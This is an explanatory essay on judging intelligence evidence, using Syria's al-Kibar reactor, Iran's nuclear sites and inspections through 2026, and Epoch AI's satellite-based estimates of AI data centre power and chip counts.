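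### The building at al-Kibar

The Syrian investigation began with information about contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians. American intelligence agencies had this information from 2001 and later traced the contacts back to about 1997. By 2003 they thought the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where. American officials explained the evidence to journalists in April 2008, seven months after Israel destroyed the site, and the transcript is in FAS's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

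In 2005 new information pointed to Dayr az Zawr province in eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite pictures of the region and found a large building in a canyon near the Euphrates, close to al-Kibar. It already looked complete from outside, and they could not tell what it was for. It lacked the obvious signs of a reactor, such as a large electricity supply, heavy ventilation or visible cooling equipment.

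The agencies identified the building only in the spring of 2007, when they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground at different stages of construction. The officials would not say who took them or which country supplied them.

Photographs can be forged, or can show a different building, so analysts first compared them with satellite pictures. Doors, windows and holes in the walls matched. The analysts could also follow one series of photographs from the top of the reactor vessel, through a crawlspace to a ventilation duct, and out through a window visible from above. This tied the equipment in the photographs to the building in the satellite pictures.

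The photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel with vertical tubes for control rods and fuel. These were arranged much like those in North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and gas to carry away heat. North Korea was the only country to have built a reactor of this type in the previous 35 years. Earlier photographs showed that the Syrians had added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid a shape that closely resembled the Yongbyon building.

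The officials also described the alternatives they had considered. An oil-fired power station would have needed turbines and fuel tanks. The site had no power lines to carry electricity away, and no pipes for irrigation or water treatment. Its pipes brought river water to an underground tank, and a separate pipeline would have returned the heated water to the Euphrates. A research reactor was possible, but the design was poorly suited to research, and Syria already had better facilities for it. The agencies also considered whether North Korea was building the reactor for its own use, but judged that it was for Syria.

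The evidence of North Korean help was less direct. North Korean officials sought equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site in 2002, and a North Korean nuclear organisation reportedly took part in a cargo shipment that probably went to al-Kibar in 2006. US officials also showed a photograph of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. Car number plates indicated that it was taken in Syria, but it was undated and did not show the two men at the reactor. A journalist pointed out that the design came from Calder Hall, an old British reactor, and had long been available, so the resemblance to Yongbyon did not by itself prove that North Koreans had built the Syrian reactor.

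The agencies had given the president four conclusions and rated their confidence in each one separately:

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the Israeli strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterwards |
| The reactor was meant to make fuel for nuclear weapons | Low |

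The last rating puzzled the journalists, since the officials also said they believed the reactor was for weapons and could think of no other use for its plutonium. The "low" rating reflected gaps in the evidence rather than a low probability that the reactor was for weapons. The agencies had found no work on a bomb, and no plant near al-Kibar to separate the plutonium from used fuel, which a weapons programme would need. They also would not say where the uranium fuel was to come from.

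The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the same day, said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, but did not mention that confidence in a weapons programme was low.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel. The Syrians blew up the remains on 10 October and buried them, but the demolition exposed thick concrete structures inside. These matched the vessel and shielded rooms in a computer model that American analysts had built from the photographs, which made the demolition a useful test of the model.

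President Bashar al-Assad denied that the building had been a nuclear facility. *US Lawmakers Discuss North Korea's Possible Nuclear Ties to Syria* (Robinson, 2008) reported that Syria also denied receiving North Korean help with a reactor. VOA reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, promised to investigate. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. This supported the Americans' main judgement but did not establish that Syria had a weapons programme.

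### What analysts could have noticed at the time

It is fairer to judge Curveball and the Syrian photographs by what analysts could have known in February 2003 and the summer of 2007 than by hindsight. Either analysts knew less about how the photographs reached their source than the public knows about Curveball's journey to Germany, or officials in 2008 were unwilling to explain it. But analysts could compare the photographs with the building without trusting whoever had taken them. Curveball's account of the trailers was hard to check except where he described their routes, and there a satellite picture contradicted him.

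The order in which the evidence arrived also mattered. Information about North Korean contacts and the province reached the agencies before the photographs, so it could not have been derived from them. In Iraq, Curveball's story came first, and analysts then looked for reports that agreed with it. Most of what they found was a few isolated reports, one of them from a known fabricator, and details that Curveball could have learned without working on biological weapons.

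Control-rod tubes in a concrete reactor vessel have very few innocent explanations, while aluminium tubes, trucks at an ammunition depot and an officer's worry about a vehicle have many. The agencies could have recognised this in 2002, and some of their specialists did. But for Iraq they often stopped once they had shown that an object could serve a weapons programme, whereas for the Syrian site they listed the alternative explanations and looked for the equipment each would need.

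Analysts also treated missing evidence differently in the two cases. They lowered their confidence that the Syrian reactor was for weapons when they could not find a plutonium separation plant, whereas in Iraq they concluded from their failure to find mobile laboratories that the Iraqis had hidden them well. The change was partly a lesson from the earlier failure, since an official at the 2008 briefing said that the distinction between evidence and assessment came from "previous experience".

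Applying the same standard to Iraq would have returned the biological estimate to roughly where it stood in December 2000, when one source had told the agencies that Iraq was producing biological agents and they could not confirm it. It would not have proved that Iraq had disarmed, because inspectors had not accounted for all its old stocks and Iraqi officials were still hiding things.

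## Iran's nuclear sites, 2002 to 2026

Between 2003 and 2025, intelligence agencies could compare much of what they believed about Iran's nuclear programme with the reports of IAEA inspectors, who regularly entered its main sites. Those inspections stopped when Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025. Governments have since disagreed about how much of the programme survived, and the inspectors do not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium is.

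The sites' purpose has always been harder to establish than their existence. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of uranium-235. Power stations usually need uranium enriched to about 5% or less and weapons generally need about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both.

### How Natanz became public

In August 2002 a dissident group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors use. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) notes that IAEA inspectors had visited Iran in 1992, after press reports of undeclared sites. Iran let them go wherever they chose, but they could only choose places they had some reason to visit. Everything they saw was consistent with peaceful use.

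Like the Iraqi exiles who supplied a fabricator to American intelligence, the dissidents wanted to damage the government they opposed. Unlike the exiles, they had named places that anyone could photograph. In March 2003 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published an analysis of commercial satellite pictures of Natanz that identified two large underground halls for centrifuges.

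Iran's agreement with the IAEA at the time required it to declare a plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz in secret did not by itself clearly break the agreement. But in June 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare some nuclear material and the places where it had processed and stored it. Goodman and Bowen (2008) point out in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* that regular inspections did not uncover the secret programmes in Iran, Iraq or Libya. Inspectors could investigate a known site thoroughly, but they depended on others to tell them where to look.

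### Watching a mountain near Qom

Iran could not easily make weapons-grade uranium at Natanz without the inspectors there noticing. American officials thought a second, secret plant would be the obvious alternative, and their agencies spent several years looking for one, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). They found one at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

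The first clue came in 2006, when the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director when the article was published, described the investigation in TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. A senior intelligence official told Fox News that spy satellites also showed underground halls being dug. These signs suggested that the site was valuable but did not reveal its purpose, since a state might also tunnel into a mountain to protect missiles or a command post. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some analysts suspected the site was a decoy, meant to draw attention away from work elsewhere.

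Jacquard said these doubts faded as American and European agencies shared information, some of it from hacking Iranian computers. Panetta acknowledged covert operations in the area but would not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell which source identified the Fordow plant. By early 2009 Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges there. American agencies then concluded with high confidence that Fordow was an enrichment plant.

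At the 2009 briefing, officials said they had information about the plant's purpose from the beginning but waited for construction to advance. A half-built tunnel could have had several uses, and they wanted evidence strong enough to persuade the IAEA and other governments. On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a second pilot enrichment plant. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced what they knew.

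The officials believed that Iran wrote the letter because it had learned that the site was no longer secret. But in the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, the intelligence agencies answered "We do not know" to the question of why Iran revealed the site at that time.

### What 3,000 centrifuges could do

American officials said Fordow would hold about 3,000 centrifuges. Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* pointed out at the time that they did not explain how they knew. Inspectors later had access to the plant, and in 2012 The New York Times reported that Iran planned to install roughly 2,800 centrifuges there and had already installed more than 2,100. The American estimate was about 7% above the planned number.

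The number of centrifuges was also the main public evidence of Fordow's purpose. According to the U.S. government's Q&A, Iran had designed Natanz to hold 54,000 centrifuges to fuel the Bushehr power station. At the same output per machine, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would need 18 years to produce what Natanz was meant to produce in one. But a bomb needs only tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, compared with the tons of low-enriched fuel used in a power reactor. The agencies calculated that Fordow could produce enough for about one weapon a year.

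Other officials spoke of one or two bombs a year, or even two or three. Some of this difference may come from uncertainty about the type of centrifuge, which would have left the plant's capacity uncertain even with an exact count of machines. Crail writes in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* that Iran was testing centrifuges based on a design that enriched uranium about two and a half times as fast as the ones at Natanz.

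Fordow was too small to supply fuel commercially, but it could have had other civilian purposes. The Q&A accepted that Iran could use it for centrifuge research. Intelligence officers interviewed for the International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment* rejected this explanation because Iran already had two test sites, both running far below capacity. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran had to spread out its facilities in case of attack. That would explain why the plant was built inside a mountain and perhaps why it was kept secret, and a reserve plant would not need to be large enough to fuel a power station. But a plant that allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium after an attack would also preserve its ability to make a bomb.

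President Obama called the size and configuration of the Fordow plant "inconsistent with a peaceful program". The more cautious Q&A said that Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation was responsible for the plant, although it stood on a military base. The evidence supported the view that Fordow gave Iran the option of making weapons-grade uranium in secret, but did not show that Iran had decided to do so.

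The plant would also have needed uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. Since inspectors were watching Iran's declared source, at Isfahan, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Iran might have a secret conversion plant or have bought the material illegally. Nobody had found such a source, just as nobody had found the plutonium plant that a weapons programme at al-Kibar would have needed.

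### The 2007 estimate and the intercepted conversations

While the CIA was watching Fordow, it also changed its view of Iran's weapons work. In 2005 American agencies had said with high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". In November 2007 they said with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They also judged, with moderate to high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing such weapons.

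A June 2007 draft largely repeated the 2005 view. Treverton recounts that important new information then led the agencies to re-examine all their evidence. Citing the New York Times, AFP (2007) reported that the agencies had obtained notes of discussions among Iranian military officials, some of whom complained bitterly about a decision in late 2003 to stop designing a nuclear weapon that would fit on a missile. Intercepted conversations supported the notes, but it was unclear whether both involved the same people.

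The estimate rested on much more than the notes and intercepts that newspapers emphasised. Outside the Beltway's *Why the NIE Did a 180 on Iran* quotes an official who said that one intercept was among more than 1,000 pieces of information in the footnotes. Treverton counts 1,500 source notes in the 140-page document.

If the notes and intercepts came from the same group of officers, the match between them was weaker evidence than it looked. The officers might have been honestly describing the end of their own project without knowing that another team was continuing the work. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which produced the estimate, allowed for such gaps and had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons programme. All the agencies had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the work by mid-2007.

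Several of President Bush's advisers suspected that Iran had staged the conversations. The agencies assigned a "red team" of officers to look for signs of deception. The team concluded that the information was not fake. Analysts also wrote an annex on other explanations for the new evidence. Under rules adopted after the mistakes about Iraq, the agencies that had collected the intelligence had to formally review their own sources.

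If Iran had faked evidence that its weapons programme had ended, it would also have confirmed that the programme had existed, which it denied. This made deception less likely, though Iran might have accepted making that admission to reduce the risk of an American attack.

### Objections to the estimate

Much of the criticism concerned the definition of a weapons programme. A footnote limited it to weapon design and secret work on converting and enriching uranium, and excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, was among those who thought this too narrow. Treverton agrees that the published summary did not make clear that how soon Iran could build a bomb depended mainly on how fast it could accumulate enriched uranium. Designing the weapon was a well-understood engineering task. The agencies still thought Iran would probably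 be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, much as they had in 2005.

Goodman and Bowen thought "suspension" would have been a better word than "halt". The agencies said that Iran could reverse its decision, and critics asked how quickly the agencies would notice a reversal, since they had taken four years to detect the halt.

The agencies also said with high confidence that Iran had stopped mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after its secret nuclear work was exposed. The officers' notes were good evidence that Iran had stopped, but explaining why required other evidence. According to a New York Times article reposted by Middle East Transparent, the notes contained no hint of the leadership's reasons. Henry Kissinger, the former Secretary of State, suggested that Iran might have been reacting to the American invasion of Iraq.

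The disclosure of Fordow also raised a question about the 2007 estimate, which said that secret enrichment work had probably not restarted by mid-2007. In 2009, officials said that Iran had begun building Fordow before March 2007. IPS argued that the estimate implied the agencies had found no evidence of a secret enrichment plant, even though they were already watching the mountain. The government's Q&A said that Fordow did not "in and of itself" contradict the estimate. This could be true if the early information about Fordow's purpose was weak, or if the agencies did not count digging tunnels as enrichment work. Otherwise, the Q&A's answer is hard to reconcile with the officials' claim that they had known Fordow's purpose from the beginning.

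Senior intelligence officials repeated the 2007 estimate's main finding until at least 2012. Twelve years after the estimate, Thomas Fingar, who had chaired the National Intelligence Council, wrote in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that reviews using newer information had upheld it several times. He was defending his own work, but by then Iranian documents had also become available.

### The archive that Israel took in 2018

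In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of Iran's nuclear weapons archive. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented some of it that April and said the agents had taken about 55,000 pages on paper and a similar amount on discs. The documents described Project Amad, an organised effort to design and build five nuclear warheads. Netanyahu said Iran had shelved the project in 2003 but kept its experts together and continued some of the work under other names.

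The archive supported the American finding that Iran had run an organised weapons programme and stopped it in 2003. It also gave more reason to doubt that all the work had stopped then. The IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that some weapons-related work continued after 2003, though it had found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

Netanyahu also showed plans for Fordow and said that Iran had designed it for weapons as part of Project Amad. If so, American officials were right in 2009 about the plant's original purpose, but the plans don't show what Iran meant to do with it after 2003. Netanyahu was trying to persuade the United States to abandon the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, so he had a reason to select the most damaging papers. But the papers were Iran's internal records, and Israel let foreign governments and the IAEA examine them.

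### Four accounts of the damage in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with cruise missiles and 30,000-pound bombs designed to penetrate deep underground. President Trump said that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The Washington Post's *Intercepted call of Iranian officials downplays damage of US attack* (2025) reported several other assessments from the following week:

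| Source | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Information available about 24 hours after the American strikes; low confidence | Programme probably set back by months; some centrifuges intact |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director, to Congress | Not made public | Several key sites destroyed, including a uranium metal plant that would take years to rebuild |
| Senior Iranian officials | Private conversation that American intelligence intercepted | Less damage than they had expected |
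| Rafael Grossi, IAEA director general | No access to the bombed sites | Very serious damage, but some facilities still standing |

The public learned of the Defense Intelligence Agency's report through a leak and of Ratcliffe's briefing through an unnamed official, so neither account was complete. The agency pointed to surviving centrifuges, while Ratcliffe emphasised the loss of the plant that turned uranium into metal for a bomb's core. That loss could delay a weapon for years even if many centrifuges had survived, but it would matter much less if Iran had a spare workshop elsewhere.

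Trump dismissed the military's early assessment of the damage to Iran's nuclear programme as inconclusive (Lonsdorf and Shivaram, 2025, *Trump says early report on damage to Iran's nuclear program was inconclusive*). According to that assessment, a full evaluation would need days or weeks of further data. The administration did not wait for those data before announcing that it had set the programme back by years.

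Satellite pictures could show craters and blocked tunnel entrances but not the underground halls. According to some reports, the explosions had sealed the entrances to two of the sites without collapsing their underground buildings. Ratcliffe told Congress that most of Iran's enriched uranium was "likely buried at Isfahan and Fordow". If he was right, the uranium still existed but was out of reach for the time being.

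### Why the intercepted officials may have been wrong

The intercepted officials wondered why the strikes had done less damage than they had feared. The White House did not dispute that the conversation took place, but called it "nonsense" to think that the officials knew what had happened beneath hundreds of feet of rubble. The objection was reasonable, because an official in Tehran may know little more about a sealed tunnel than an American analyst does, and a week after the attack Iran's own engineers might not have been inside.

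The officials could also have been repeating false reports from their subordinates. Barak Ravid, an Israeli journalist quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said that Israeli intelligence had intercepted communications suggesting that Iranian military officials had been giving political leaders false accounts of the situation. Unlike the radar crews who tracked German flying bombs, an officer who has just failed to defend a nuclear site has good reason to tell his superiors that the damage is slight.

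The meaning of "less than expected" is also unclear. If the officials had expected to lose everything, they could have said the same after losing three-quarters of their centrifuges.

Finally, the officials may have known or suspected that others were listening. The Business Standard's *Intercepted Iranian communications downplay damage from US attack, Washington Post reports* says that a source who confirmed the intercept to Reuters doubted that the officials were being truthful. Officials who expect an eavesdropper might play down the damage to suggest that bombing does not work, or exaggerate it to discourage further attacks. In public, Ayatollah Khamenei, the supreme leader, said that the Americans had been "unable to do anything important", while his foreign minister said that the effects "were not little".

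The conversation still had some value as evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials would talk like this 60% of the time if the damage was limited and 40% of the time if it was severe. An analyst who had thought limited damage 50% likely would then raise that estimate to 60%. That change would justify looking for more evidence, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how many centrifuges had survived.

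### The uranium that inspectors cannot verify

Before the June 2025 strikes, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily and were the best source of information about the programme. The strikes damaged the programme but also ended the inspections. The inspectors suspended their work when the attacks began, and the agency withdrew them at the end of the month for their safety. In July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

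The IAEA's last figure for Iran's most sensitive material was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. In late 2025 the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that this stock had probably survived. Iranian officials said Iran had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, but inspectors could not verify this.

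An IAEA report gave no current size, composition or location for Iran's enriched uranium, according to an Associated Press account that PBS published on 27 February 2026. The next day the United States and Israel began another war against Iran and hit nuclear sites again. The most intense fighting ended in April. The new strikes had not helped inspectors find the uranium, and in June the IAEA's overall assessment was much the same, according to Shafaq News.

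By November 2026 the inspectors' information was as follows:

| Material or site | What the IAEA knows | Access since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg before the strikes; present amount and location unverified | None |
| Less enriched uranium | 8,599.6 kg before the strikes; present amount and location unverified | None |
| Bombed enrichment sites | No sign of repair or rebuilding in October 2026 | None |
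| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Exact location and condition unknown | None; never inspected |
| Bushehr power station | Uses Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5% | Inspectors visited in September 2026 |

The quantities come from The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, which describes the IAEA report of 13 November. In that report, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, but it did not accuse Iran of diverting any. The Iranian news site Tabnak stressed this distinction when it published the text.

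Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that the agency had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, but that satellites were no substitute for access on the ground, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The absence of visible repairs is fairly good evidence that Iran has not rebuilt a large plant on the surface, but much weaker evidence about work underground, especially since Fordow's centrifuges fitted inside a mountain. The uranium is even easier to hide, because 440 kilograms would fit in a few trucks.

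The new plant at Isfahan is a particular concern. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit, but the bombing began first (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). Diplomats suspect that the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran also stored uranium enriched to 60%. Satellites have photographed vehicles near the tunnels, but inspectors cannot tell whether the plant contains nuclear material.

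According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that Iran would not let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's conditions. Iran has also accused its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. The refusal is weak evidence of Iran's intentions, because a government that expects more bombing has a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it plans to build a weapon.

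The State Department is now publicly offering 20 million dollars, and possible relocation, to people with information about Iran's nuclear work. Somebody who helped move the uranium could reveal where it went, which satellite images cannot show. But the offer will also appeal to fabricators like Curveball, and while Iran keeps inspectors out, analysts will have few ways to check their claims.

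## Measuring a known AI data centre from outside

The chips in an AI data centre are as hard to see as the centrifuges inside the mountain at Fordow. But the chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Analysts who know where a data centre is can therefore estimate its size by counting its cooling fans, much as a CIA engineer estimated the power supply of Soviet atomic plants from a photograph of a control room. It is much harder to find out who is using the computers and what for.

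### What a training site needs

A developer trains a large AI model by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips together, often for months. The chips need a great deal of electricity and cooling. They constantly exchange results, so they also need very fast network links, and technicians have to replace the parts that fail. The chips, racks and network cables are indoors, while much of the power and cooling equipment is outside.

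Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. In China the substation is often inside a building, with only its cables visible. Parked cars show that people are at work, but not what they are doing.

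Some sites lack one of these features. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite pictures of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

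The researchers then assemble a series of dated satellite images. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse, but frequent enough to show when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says his team concentrates on cooling because it often has little direct information about power.

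Air-cooled chillers have many small fans, while cooling towers have a few large ones. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat each type of unit can remove, given its fans and floor space. It then calculates IT power, which is the electricity that the computers themselves can draw:

IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

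The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. Dividing IT power by the power needed for one chip, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. The last step converts that number to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. One H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a chip half as fast counts as half an H100.

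Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors found so far are smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But the researchers had tuned the model on those same cases, so this was not an independent test. They think 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

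A permit can provide a more independent check. At a Google building in Omaha, the model estimated the combined capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each of the site's first three buildings at 79 MW of IT power. Spare cooling capacity may explain the difference, but even a very accurate cooling estimate evidently leaves room for error in estimating IT power.

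Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, which was implausible for a building of that size. The researchers later learned they had treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers.

### A worked example

Suppose a site has 100 air-cooled chillers that can each remove 1.6 MW of heat, or 160 MW in total. Dividing by an overhead of 1.15 gives an IT power of 139 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* uses the same figure for 100,000 H100s, or 1.39 kW each, so the site could run about 100,000 H100s.

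If the estimate of cooling capacity is off by a factor of two, the true number could be between 50,000 and 200,000. With the more typical error of a factor of 1.4, the range is about 71,000 to 140,000.

Now suppose that the local electricity company has agreed to supply at most 210 MW, and the site has only emergency generators of its own. Epoch AI normally assumes that a data centre outside the largest cloud companies needs 1.4 times as much power in total as its IT equipment uses. That equipment could then draw at most 150 MW, enough for 108,000 H100s. If a delivery record also shows that 90,000 H100s have reached the site, the range narrows to between 90,000 and 108,000. The lower figure assumes that the chips are installed. Analysts once made a similar assumption about parts for German flying bombs and were misled.

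Records of a real site seldom agree closely. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Backup generator permits are a common source, but some of the largest sites have much less backup power than they need at full load.

The example also assumes that the chips are H100s. The table below scales figures from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, *Colossus 1* and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* to the same 139 MW:

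| Chips | Site | H100-equivalents in 139 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Alibaba Zhangbei | 26,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Huawei Horinger | 66,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | 163,000 |

The best chips in the table provide about six times as much computing power per watt as the worst. Guessing the wrong chip could therefore cause a larger error than misjudging the cooling by a factor of two.

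When Epoch AI does not know the chip type, it infers it from what the owner was probably buying about three months earlier. Some of its chip ownership data comes from its own study of data centres, which creates a risk of circular reporting, so it uses only the ownership figures that do not depend on the data centre estimates.

A company document can give both the type and the number of chips. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, published a filing before selling shares to the public. The filing described two groups of about 110,000 Nvidia chips each at the site, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI used these figures to calculate an IT power of 946 MW for June 2026. The cooling equipment in the pictures could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, which is enough for most of the chips.

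### Ajman and Memphis

In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data centre, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more hopeful, based on two case studies. Its author is a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's methods.

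The first case is a 100 MW data centre that Khazna, an Emirati company, is building in Ajman. The study compares the company's announcements with pictures from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth:

| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the pictures show |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Work has begun; the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | Disturbed ground and the outline of the site on 14 October |
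| April 2025 | "Steel structures" complete; first phase due in December 2026 | Foundations unfinished on 3 April |
| August 2025 | | Steelwork at best nearly complete; bare foundations at the eastern end |
| November 2025 | | Roof well advanced |

The 3 April picture was taken 18 days before the claim about the steel, so it could not disprove the claim by itself. But pictures from May and June showed builders still covering the foundations with what looked like concrete. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if it meant the frame of the building, the announcement was at least about four months early. The opening date also slipped by more than a year. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to build, so an analyst could have doubted the original date without any pictures.

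The second case is Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. In July 2024 the city's electricity company published a satellite picture marking an 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW one. A later picture showed a third substation about the same size as the second, which suggested another 150 MW. The electricity company confirmed that figure in May 2025, before the Federation of American Scientists published its study, so the example shows how the reasoning works but was not a blind test.

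The estimate from the cooling equipment had a much wider range, 200 to 500 MW, which included the published capacity of 300 MW.

According to the study, xAI had a permit for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. An analyst who estimated the site's power supply from the permit would have missed 20 of the 35 turbines.

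xAI also changed the cooling at Memphis while the data centre was running. By September 2025 it had removed some of the chillers and was installing large cooling towers. Epoch AI cut its estimate from 340 to 268 MW, then restored it in November, when the third substation was due to start supplying power. The chips may have been there throughout, since cooling limits how many can run at once and a company may have installed more.

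### How much of the world the database covers

Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites when it opened in November 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put their capacity at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15% of the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. By 3 December 2026 it was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is presumably so wide because the world total is also an estimate.

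In September 2026, Globaia's *The Build-out* counted only three Chinese sites among the 86, and attributed this to the limits of open sources. But Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab, a single city in Inner Mongolia, had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025. Many of these may be small or unfinished, but three sites can't be a fair sample of the country.

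Epoch AI's information about Chinese sites also varies in quality, as its entries for Horinger, Zhangbei and a campus in Ulanqab show. The last comes from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | High-resolution pictures | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 7, latest August 2026 | How full the racks are |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 4, latest May 2026 | Whether ByteDance owns and uses the chips |
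| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | 2, latest December 2025 | Whether the chips are H20s |

Horinger is the best documented. The pictures show water vapour above some of the towers and coloured smears on some of the fans, which means the fans were turning. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that four buildings there have 286 MW of cooling, compared with a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026.

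But Epoch AI expects only 216 MW of IT power when all four are running. It reduces its figures because companies had reportedly filled only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding development zone. Pictures of the roof can't show how many of its own racks Huawei has filled. The true figure is about a third higher if it has filled all of them, and about a third lower if it has filled half.

American sites often have detailed permits online, while the Chinese entries rely more on assumptions about building times and chip supplies. But in September 2026 a local government notice reported that one of the Horinger buildings had passed a completion check, which helped Epoch AI estimate when the building would open.

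### Who uses the chips, and how heavily

In May 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI developer, agreed to rent all the computing power at Colossus 1. The next month Epoch AI examined a new picture of the site and found no major changes since February except some solar panels. A different company had probably taken over the use of one of the world's largest AI data centres without any visible sign. Colossus 2 has three users, and pictures cannot show how they divide its computing power.

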